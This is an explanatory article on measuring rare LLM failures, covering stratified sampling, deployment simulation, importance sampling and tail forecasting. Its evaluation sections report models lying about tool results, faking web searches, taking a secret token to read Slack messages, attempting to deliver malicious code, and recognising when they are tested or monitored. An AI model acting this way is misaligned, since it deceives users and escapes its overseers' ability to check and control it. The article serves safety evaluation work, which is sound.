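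If there is room for only two extra lines, the worst stratum and the count of severe failures are probably the most useful. From these, the shop can see that it should keep staff in charge of refunds and account deletions and let the chatbot handle store information and order tracking. CVaR is harder to act on because it doesn't identify the requests that cause the losses.

Developers could make a model look better by choosing the strata or the worst fraction after seeing the results, so they should choose both before the test. They could also publish the grade and stratum of every answer without revealing the prompts. Readers could then calculate the statistics they care about, and the bounds from Snell and colleagues would suit this because they hold for every percentile at once.

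## How should test cases be sampled?

A random sample of 1,000 requests to the shop's chatbot would include only about ten account deletions, even though failures on deletions account for most of the cost. The shop could test many more deletions, then correct for the extra cases when it calculates the average. This is called stratified sampling, and it can improve the estimate for the whole chatbot as well as for deletions.

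### Stratified sampling

The tester divides the prompt distribution into strata, draws a random sample from each one, and weights the results by each stratum's share of real traffic:

estimated average error rate = Σ w_g r_g,

where w_g is the share of traffic in stratum g and r_g is the failure rate in the sample from it. With n_g tests in stratum g, the variance of this estimate is

Σ w_g² s_g² / n_g.

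Here s_g is the standard deviation of a single result in the stratum. For a pass-or-fail test, it is √(p_g(1 − p_g)), where p_g is the stratum's true failure rate.

For a fixed total of n tests, the variance is lowest when each stratum's number of tests is proportional to its share times its standard deviation:

n_g = n × w_g s_g / Σ w_j s_j.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934.

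Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.05% of requests in 99% of its traffic and on 10% of requests in the other 1%, so its average error rate is about 0.15%. The tester can run 10,000 tests.

1. The standard deviation is √(0.0005 × 0.9995), or 0.0224, in the large stratum and √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3, in the small one.
2. Multiplying by the shares of traffic gives 0.0221 and 0.0030, which add up to 0.0251.
3. The small stratum therefore gets 0.0030/0.0251, or 11.9%, of the tests. That is about 1,190, and the large stratum gets the other 8,810.
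4. With this allocation, the standard error is the sum from step 2 divided by √n, which is 0.0251/100, or 0.025 percentage points.

The table compares this with other ways to use the 10,000 tests.

| Design | Tests in the small stratum | Standard error, overall rate (points) | Standard error, small stratum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | About 100 | 0.039 | 3.0 |
| Strata in proportion to traffic | 100 | 0.037 | 3.0 |
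| Neyman allocation | About 1,190 | 0.025 | 0.87 |
| Half the tests in each stratum | 5,000 | 0.032 | 0.42 |

A tester would need about 23,600 randomly sampled tests to match the overall precision of Neyman allocation. Almost all of the gain comes from taking more tests from the small stratum, since dividing the traffic into strata without changing the proportions barely helps. A tester who cares most about the small stratum could give it half the tests and still get a better overall estimate than with random sampling.

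The weights are essential. With Neyman allocation, the tester can expect about 4 failures in the large stratum and 119 in the small one. Dividing the total by 10,000 without applying the weights gives an error rate of 1.2%, about eight times the true figure.

### When the failure rates are unknown

Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates the test is supposed to measure, but a rough guess at them is often enough. If the tester guessed 0.1% and 5% instead of 0.05% and 10%, the standard error would be 0.026 points, close to the lowest possible.

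A very small pilot test can be worse than a guess. Suppose the tester runs ten tests in each stratum. The large stratum will almost certainly have no failures, so its estimated standard deviation is zero. If the small stratum has at least one failure, the formula assigns all the remaining tests to the small stratum. The overall standard error is then 0.70 points, about 18 times as large as with simple random sampling. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025) notes that early estimates of the standard deviation are unstable and that a stratum's sample can fall to zero.

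*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also starts with ten tests per stratum, but it avoids estimated standard deviations of zero by adding half a success and half a failure to each stratum's results. After ten passes, the estimated success rate is 10.5/11, or 95.5%, and the estimated standard deviation is 0.21. This prevents the worst outcome but works poorly for rare failures, because the estimate is far above the large stratum's true standard deviation of 0.022. In the example, the small stratum would get about 110 tests if its pilot had no failures and 170 if it had one, far fewer than the optimal 1,190.

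*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than giving every stratum the same number of tests. One solution is to update the allocation as results come in, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) does. A developer with thousands of graded answers from an earlier model can also use that model's failure rates as initial estimates for the new model.

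### Using a smaller model to choose the strata

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a small, cheap model to predict which questions a larger one will find difficult. The small model answers every question ten times. Liu and colleagues group the answers that mean the same thing and calculate the entropy,

−Σ q log q,

where q is the share of answers in each group. Entropy is 0 when all ten answers agree and 2.3 when they all differ. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest form four more of equal size. The small model's consistency also determines how many questions from each stratum the larger model has to answer.

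On four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than random sampling for the same precision. With GPT-5.4 on a test of graduate-level science, for example, 22 graded answers gave the same precision as 30 randomly sampled ones.

These savings are modest compared with the worked example, where Neyman allocation cuts the number of tests by more than half, probably mainly because the strata in a typical benchmark differ less. On a general-knowledge test, even an allocation based on the larger model's true results reduced the mean squared error by only 17%, and the method of Liu and colleagues reduced it by 16%. Their method also deliberately limits how unevenly it samples. A question in the least certain stratum can be at most 1.7 times as likely to enter the test as one in the most certain stratum, while the best ratio in the worked example is about 13.

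They also tried giving each question its own weight, based on the small model's uncertainty, but this was no better than random sampling. If the small model is confident about a question that the larger one gets wrong, that question is rarely sampled, and it has an enormous weight when it is. In stratified sampling, every question in a stratum has the same weight, so one such question can't dominate the result.

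### Weak groups that nobody has named

A tester can also look for groups on which the model itself does badly. A typical search works as follows:

1. Convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar prompts have similar numbers.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the prompts into groups, often called slices.
3. Grade the model's answers and rank the slices by failure rate.
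4. Have a person or a language model describe what the prompts in the worst slices have in common.
5. Collect new prompts that fit the description and test the model on them.

Clustering finds a weakness only if the failing prompts are close together in the representation. This is why Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could separate chest X-rays with and without a drain but not the known groups in their bone and joint X-rays. Clustering would probably also miss the juggling problems that gpt-oss got wrong, because changing a fraction to 2/7 hardly changes a problem's meaning.

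The choice of clustering algorithm may matter less. Liu and colleagues compared four ways to form strata from the same entropy scores, and the mean squared error ranged from 83.7% to 86.1% of that of random sampling. Part of that difference is noise, since with 100 graded answers their method even beat the allocation that should have been optimal.

### False alarms

Suppose a model fails 2% of the time on every kind of prompt, and a tester divides 10,000 answers into 200 slices of 50. By chance, three or four slices will typically have a failure rate of 8% or more.

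The tester could keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% by flagging only slices with at least 7 failures in 50 answers. But a slice with a true failure rate of 8% would reach that threshold only 10% of the time, so the tester would miss most of the real problems.

Collecting fresh data for the suspicious slices works better. The tester flags every slice with at least 4 failures, collects 200 new answers for each, and confirms the problem if at least 10 of the new answers fail. The chance of confirming any false alarm is less than 3%, while a slice with a true failure rate of 8% has about a 55% chance of passing both steps. This requires only about 700 extra answers for the false alarms, plus 200 for each real problem the tester flags. The new answers must be to new prompts, since repeating the old ones would only show that those prompts are difficult.

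When collecting more data is too expensive, the tester can move the estimates for small slices toward the average:

adjusted rate = (failures + k × m) / (n + k),

where n is the number of answers in the slice, m is the average error rate, and k controls the strength of the adjustment. With m at 2% and k at 100, a slice with 5 failures in 50 answers goes from 10% to 4.7%. One with 100 failures in 1,000 only drops from 10% to 9.3%, because there is much more evidence for it.

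The value of k should depend on how much the slices' true rates vary. If their variance is v, a common choice is m(1 − m)/v − 1, so a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points gives a k of about 100. Shrinking the estimates lowers their error on average, but it can hide a small group that really does get bad service, so the tester should also report the original counts.

### Replaying real conversations

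The weights in a stratified sample have to come from real traffic, which usually only the company running a chatbot can see. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation that uses this traffic directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
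2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Another model checks every reply for 20 known behaviors, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. The share of replies with a behavior is the forecast of its prevalence, meaning how often it will occur in real use.
5. After release, OpenAI grades real replies in the same way and compares them with the forecast.

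The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments. The rates may differ in the traffic it left out.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. If a behavior occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

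Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For behaviors whose prevalence changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the usual test did so in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

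The gap between 92% and 54% comes from only five of the 13 cases. Three involved extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the hard prompts, so those prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction. The other two involved help with violent crime. This is reasonable evidence that the hard prompts have blind spots, but 13 cases are too few to say how much better the simulation is in general.

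### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with the simplest forecast, that nothing will change, on all 20 behaviors. The simulation was closer for 11 of them, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor on these behaviors, and nobody knows before a release which behaviors will change that much.

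The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Actual rate, previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

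The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any difference from its real replies had to come from the simulation rather than a change in what users asked. They found that the simulation caused most of the large errors, and that without this problem the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed.

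The timing of the forecasts also matters. OpenAI's first forecasts for GPT-5.4, registered before the release, were not significantly better than either the hard prompts or the assumption of no change. OpenAI then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. These were clearly better than the hard prompts (p = 0.006), though the advantage was smaller after the team corrected errors in the comparison (p = 0.047).

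The simulation did better at finding a new problem. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that release. But this was a retrospective test on a single behavior that was fairly common at the time.

### Hard prompts and random samples

The two kinds of test have opposite weaknesses. Hard prompts produce plenty of failures to study but say little about how common those failures are. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company itself warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. The results for GPT-5.4 show how large the difference can be:

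| Type of content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Help with nonviolent crime | 0.0% | 0.011% |

Of these four types, graphic violence had the highest failure rate on the hard prompts, but in real traffic it was an eighth as common as sexual content. The model never failed the hard prompts on nonviolent crime, but it helped with nonviolent crime in about one of every 9,000 real replies.

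A random sample gives the right proportions but misses rare events. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. Potts and Sudhof cite a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day, and at that volume a failure in one of every 10 million messages would occur 260 times a day.

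Finding a new kind of failure takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new behavior if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. With 700,000 conversations, they could expect to detect up to ten new behaviors with 95% confidence, provided each occurred in at least about 1 in 35,000 replies. A behavior at that rate appears 20 times on average, so it is unlikely to appear fewer than ten times by chance. If the audit can miss a behavior that appears ten times, the minimum rate it can reliably detect is higher.

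Random samples of old conversations also go out of date. Rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week within a single release than between releases, though OpenAI's updates to the system prompt may have caused some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available.

Outside researchers can run a similar test on public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time, which is above chance but too unreliable for deciding which model to release.

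### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |
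| The model's reasoning mentions that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others |

The standard tests were easy to recognize from features such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The simulation's rates are close to those for real traffic, as expected, since the simulation uses real conversations up to the final reply. These measures can't detect when a model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

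Coding agents are harder to test realistically because an agent may call tools hundreds of times in a single run, and these calls can depend on or change files and systems outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. In one experiment, a judge had to tell a real run from a simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only versions of network services.

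OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI, Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed the same 54,218 coding tasks from the company's employees. A monitor flagged severe misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one of Astra's flagged runs, it was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications but took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

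Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. So the replayed tasks were much less convincing to Astra than the chat simulation had been to GPT-5.2. Among tasks where neither model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognized the test, although a model can be aware without saying so.

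These results also show that a measured failure rate depends heavily on which cases are tested. In the hacking scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues wrote, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders 32% of the time. A random sample of employees' coding tasks would contain few such situations, if any.

### Combining the two approaches

Williams and colleagues suggest combining the strengths of both kinds of test through stratified sampling, which means replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then reweighting the results to match real traffic.

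Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, and a classifier that takes little compute can flag 0.1% of conversations that contain 90% of these failures. The failure rate among flagged conversations is then about 1 in 11,000. Replaying 500,000 of them would produce about 45 failures, whereas replaying a million random conversations would have about a one-in-ten chance of producing any. Multiplying the failure rate among flagged conversations by their 0.1% share of traffic gives an estimate that 9 in 100 million of all conversations are both flagged and failures. The developer would need at least 500 million conversations to get 500,000 flagged ones, and only the largest companies have that many.

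No published study seems to have sampled and reweighted a company's own traffic in this way, but several have used similar methods. Liu and colleagues did so to estimate accuracy on benchmarks, where failures are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. Eshra and colleagues sampled more heavily from prompts that made models write far too much or repeat themselves, then calculated how likely such behavior was across a fixed distribution of prompts. They generated these prompts artificially and warn that their figures don't estimate how common the behavior is in real use. Automated red-teaming also concentrates on likely failures, but it usually gives no way to recover their probability.

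Reweighting can't correct for failures that the classifier doesn't anticipate. If the developer also replays 500,000 random conversations from the other 99.9% of traffic, it will almost certainly see no failures there. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the failure rate in that traffic is 6 in a million, 60 times the true overall rate in this example. The developer would have a good estimate of the failures it expected but only a loose upper bound on the rest. Williams and colleagues add that if a new model can do things earlier ones couldn't, it may fail in ways that old conversations don't trigger, however the developer samples them.

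## How can failures too rare to sample be estimated?

Suppose a tester wants to measure an average error rate of about 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million. For a small rate m, the standard error from n random tests is about √(m/n), so the tester needs

n ≈ m/SE² = 0.00001/0.000001² = 10 million tests.

Those tests would produce about 100 failures. The number of failures determines the precision of the estimate, and 100 failures give a standard error of about 10% of the rate, however rare they are. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10 million that precisely would take a billion tests.

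Wu and Hilton (2024) describe the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. If the failure rate is far below 1/n, a sample of n tests almost always contains no failures, so it can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 billion from one 10 billion times lower. They studied a very simple kind of output, in which the model's most probable next token (a word or part of a word) is a particular one.

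Researchers have since tried to estimate the probability of rare failures in whole answers. Some sample failures more often than they really occur and correct for the oversampling, some reach severe failures in stages, starting from milder ones, and some extrapolate from the most failure-prone prompts in a small test.

### Importance sampling

In stratified sampling, a tester takes more cases from a few defined groups. In importance sampling, the tester can give every prompt its own chance of being drawn. Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in the prompt distribution and Q(x) its probability in the test. If f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimated average error rate from N tests is

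(1/N) Σ f(x_i) · P(x_i)/Q(x_i), with each x_i drawn from Q.

The ratio P/Q is the weight, which corrects for how much the tester oversampled the prompt. The expected value of one term is

Σ Q(x) · p(x) · P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) p(x) = E[p(x)].

Q cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true rate on average, whatever Q the tester chose. This holds only if Q(x) is above zero for every prompt that can occur and can cause a failure.

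Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions about drug doses, which are 1 in 1,000 of its requests, and never fails on anything else. Its average error rate is 1 in 100,000. A tester runs 20,000 tests, half of them dose questions. Dose questions are then 500 times as common in the test as in real traffic, so each gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. About 100 of them fail, and the estimated error rate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, or 1 in 100,000. The standard error is about 1 in a million. Getting the same standard error from tests drawn at random from real traffic would take about 10 million of them.

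The estimate can be badly wrong if the model also fails on requests the tester rarely samples. Suppose it fails on 1 in 100,000 of all other requests, so the true rate is about 2 in 100,000. The 10,000 tests of other requests will include none of these failures 90% of the time, and the tester will then report half the true rate, with a narrow confidence interval. If one such failure does appear, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 11 in 100,000. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a single run will almost certainly be wrong.

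### Learning where the failures are

The best choice of Q makes each prompt's probability proportional to P(x)p(x), its contribution to the average error rate. Nobody can calculate this in advance, because it depends on the failure probabilities that the test is supposed to measure. Kim and colleagues approximate it with the cross-entropy method, which learns from the failures it finds. They applied it to their math templates, where failures often cluster on a few numbers:

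1. Start with every value in every blank equally likely. Draw a batch of variants, test the model on them and keep the failures.
2. Weight each failure by P/Q. For each blank, calculate what share of the weighted failures each value accounts for.
3. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way toward those shares. If there were no failures, leave the probabilities as they are.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.
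5. Mix the result with the original even distribution, draw variants from the mixture and calculate the reweighted estimate.

When gpt-oss does the juggling problem, for example, the method starts by drawing the fraction 2/7 in 3.2% of variants. Across all the variants, 82% of failures have that fraction. If the same is true of the first round's failures, the method raises the probability of drawing 2/7 to 0.9 × 3.2% + 0.1 × 82%, or about 11%. After ten rounds, it draws 2/7 about 55% of the time.

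The mixing in step 5 keeps rare failures from getting enormous weights. If 10% of the draws come from the even distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

Kim and colleagues measured the savings by dividing the number of tests needed under even sampling by the number their method needs for a confidence interval of the same width. The second number includes the tests used for learning. The table gives the savings for six combinations of model and problem, along with the largest total variation distance, which they use to measure how concentrated the failures are.

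| Model and problem | Largest distance | Savings with the smallest vote | Savings with the largest vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 0.983 | 1.1 | 156 |
| Qwen, sugar and water | 0.940 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| gpt-oss, juggling | 0.895 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss, dice | 0.699 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen, popcorn | 0.339 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini, popcorn | 0.208 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The 156-fold saving is exceptional. Across the 17 combinations that still had failures with the largest vote, the median saving was 4.6-fold and the second-highest was 17-fold. With the smallest vote, the median was about 2-fold, and savings for single answers would probably be lower. Savings are usually greater with larger votes because the remaining failures are more concentrated.

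The method also needs failures to learn from. The lowest rate Kim and colleagues measured was 0.017%, or 17 in 100,000. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, even a first round of 100,000 tests would have a 37% chance of producing no failures.

The method can also miss patterns that involve more than one blank, because it adjusts each blank separately. Suppose a model failed only when two blanks held the same number. Every number would be equally common among the failures, so the method would not sample matching pairs more often.

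Another concern is that a tester who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which settings give reliable confidence intervals. Kim and colleagues counted savings only at settings where at least 98 of 100 repeated intervals contained the true rate, which they could check because they had already collected answers to every variant.

Even so, more precise estimates can separate models that look the same on an ordinary test. With a vote over 16 answers, gpt-oss and Qwen were both more than 99.9% accurate on variants of a problem about fish, but gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of them and Qwen on 0.061%.

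### Estimating the risk of one prompt

Importance sampling can also estimate p(x) for a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues sample answers to the prompt from a less safe variant of the model, which gives harmful answers more often and so produces enough of them to measure. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant, so that the result estimates p(x) for the original model.

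They first sampled directly from five open models to see whether such estimates were needed. They used 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
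| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single answer used the model's most probable word at each step, while the 10,000 answers were sampled randomly, so the two columns differ in how words were chosen as well as in the number of attempts.

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. With so many answers, wrongly flagging just 1 in 7,400 harmless ones would give about 74% of requests at least one flagged answer, even if the model had never given a harmful one. But only 17.9% of Olmo's requests had a flagged answer, so the judge wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. If it was equally accurate on Llama 3.1 8B, wrong flags would explain at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points.

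Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also tested the method on flattery and made-up facts, using two models and 20 innocent but leading questions for each behavior. The method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two behaviors.

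A single grading mistake can distort the estimate more here than in direct sampling. Suppose the variant gives a harmful answer half the time and the original does so once in 10,000. Harmful answers then have an average weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and harmless ones average about 2. In a sample of 500, about 250 harmful answers together produce the correct estimate of 0.01%. If the judge marks one refusal as harmful, that answer adds about 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, which raises the estimate to about 41 times the true rate.

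The estimate's accuracy also depends on how much the variant differs from the original model. A variant that is too similar rarely gives harmful answers, while most harmful answers from one that is too different are ones the original would almost never give, so the estimate depends on a few answers with large weights. Angell and colleagues chose a variant for each model automatically, using 10% of the requests. They also mixed the original model's probabilities into the variant's, so that any answer the original could give had some chance of appearing.

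Some of the reported probabilities are extremely low, including about 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. Nobody has checked estimates that low. The comparison with direct sampling left out requests where none of the 10,000 answers was harmful, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for probabilities far below 1 in 10,000.

A precise estimate for one prompt also may not apply to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective rewrite. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favors ones that are too high by chance, so they also sampled answers directly for 100 of the requests. With 100 answers per prompt, Llama 3.1 8B gave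 at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the rewrites with the highest estimates.

The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues also tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before they answer.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't need a second one. They periodically shift the remaining effort toward partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare failure. They judge this likelihood from the model's internal representations, so this method also needs access to the model's internals.

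### Successive thresholds

Kim and colleagues' method learns nothing from a batch without failures, since every success counts the same. If a tester can score how close each answer came to failing, even a batch without failures shows where to look next. Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, uses such scores to divide a rare event into a series of more common ones:

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(failure given the last step),

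where each F is a higher threshold on the score.

Eshra and colleagues built their framework, RareTrap, on this idea. In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to a random prompt:

1. They drew 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. They kept the 100 prompts behind those answers and made small random changes to them. They accepted a changed prompt only if its answer also had at least 878 tokens, and otherwise counted the previous prompt again. This gave a new set of 1,000 after 900 more tests, and the longest tenth of its answers had at least 1,719 tokens.
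3. They repeated the process from 1,719 tokens, which led to a threshold of 8,118.
4. They repeated it once more from 8,118 tokens. In the final set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 0.0335%, from 3,700 tests. The same number of random tests would have produced only about one answer that long.

Each additional factor of ten in rarity takes only 900 more tests, so estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 5,500. But each step adds some error. If the prompts in each set were independent, the standard error of each 10% share would be about 9.5% of its value, and the combined error over six steps would be about 23%. The real error is larger because each set contains many slight variations on the same prompts.

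Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases. In each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy at much lower probabilities, where direct sampling can't provide a check.

Subset simulation works only if severe failures can be reached through milder ones. That is plausible when the failure is an extremely long answer. But suppose a model behaves dangerously only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Scores for prompts without the phrase wouldn't show which were closer to it, so raising the threshold step by step wouldn't lead to the failure. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes using learned representations to define the steps, which could help when the obvious score isn't informative.

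Tied scores also cause problems, because if many answers have the same length, the share above a threshold may not be 10%. RareTrap doesn't correct for this. In one test of Qwen3-14B, two successive thresholds were both 275 tokens, and Eshra and colleagues report no estimate for it.

### Why RareTrap's probabilities are artificial

RareTrap needs prompts that it can change by small amounts, which is hard to do with ordinary sentences. Eshra and colleagues therefore start with 200 random numbers and use a small language model's numerical representation of its vocabulary to turn them into a 40-token prompt. The prompt is usually a meaningless string of characters from several writing systems.

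This gives every prompt an exact probability, but real users don't send prompts like these. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with a safety filter before the model could answer.

Even within this artificial setting, the results depend on which small model produces the prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B exceeded 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.93% of prompts built from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Other estimates changed by up to about 100-fold when Eshra and colleagues switched the small model.

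The estimates are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts. With prompts from the small Qwen model, the chance of exceeding 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models. This is good evidence that some models handle nonsense much worse than others, but it may not predict which would waste the most computing time on real requests.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

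A tester who has estimated p(x) for a sample of prompts may want to know how bad the worst prompt will be once the model has many more users. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a p(x) of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

Angell and colleagues used this formula to predict the highest risk among 70% of their rewritten requests from the other 30%. It works well when the two sets are of similar size. But if no tested prompt exceeds τ, the observed F(τ) is 1, so the formula gives a probability of zero however large n is.

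Jones and colleagues forecast beyond the highest observed value by extending the trend among the most failure-prone prompts. They convert each p(x) to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p and has no upper or lower limit. They then assume that the share of prompts with a score above ψ shrinks exponentially at the high end, so its logarithm is a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

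This amounts to assuming that the scores have a tail index of 0. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test.

Let Q be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Then

log(1/n) = aQ + b, so Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula printed in their paper has log n − b in place of log n + b. This appears to be a misprint, because it contradicts the line before it and the derivation in their appendix. Converting Q back to a probability gives the forecast:

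p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts, and the fitted line gives a p of 1 in a million for the top 1% of prompts and 1 in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when n increases from 100 to 1,000. Because the line is straight, −log p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 6.1 at 10,000 prompts and 4.1 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore have a p of about e^(−4.1), or 1.7%. In this example, a is −5.68 and b is −19.5, and the printed formula would instead give 99.6%.

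### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model generate up to 100,000 requests for each substance and made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000. In most of the experiments, p was the probability that a Claude model would give one specific harmful sentence. They could calculate this probability without sampling, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

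They compared their forecasts with a log-normal fit, which uses the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. That fit depends mainly on typical prompts, while their method uses only the ten worst. The table shows average errors as factors, so 50 means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests | 50 | 250 |
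| Share of requests with p above a set level | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test requests | 20 | 300 |

Fitting the highest scores was clearly better, but a 50-fold error is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The typical error fell with larger tests, from a factor of about 100 with 100 test requests to about 20 with 1,000.

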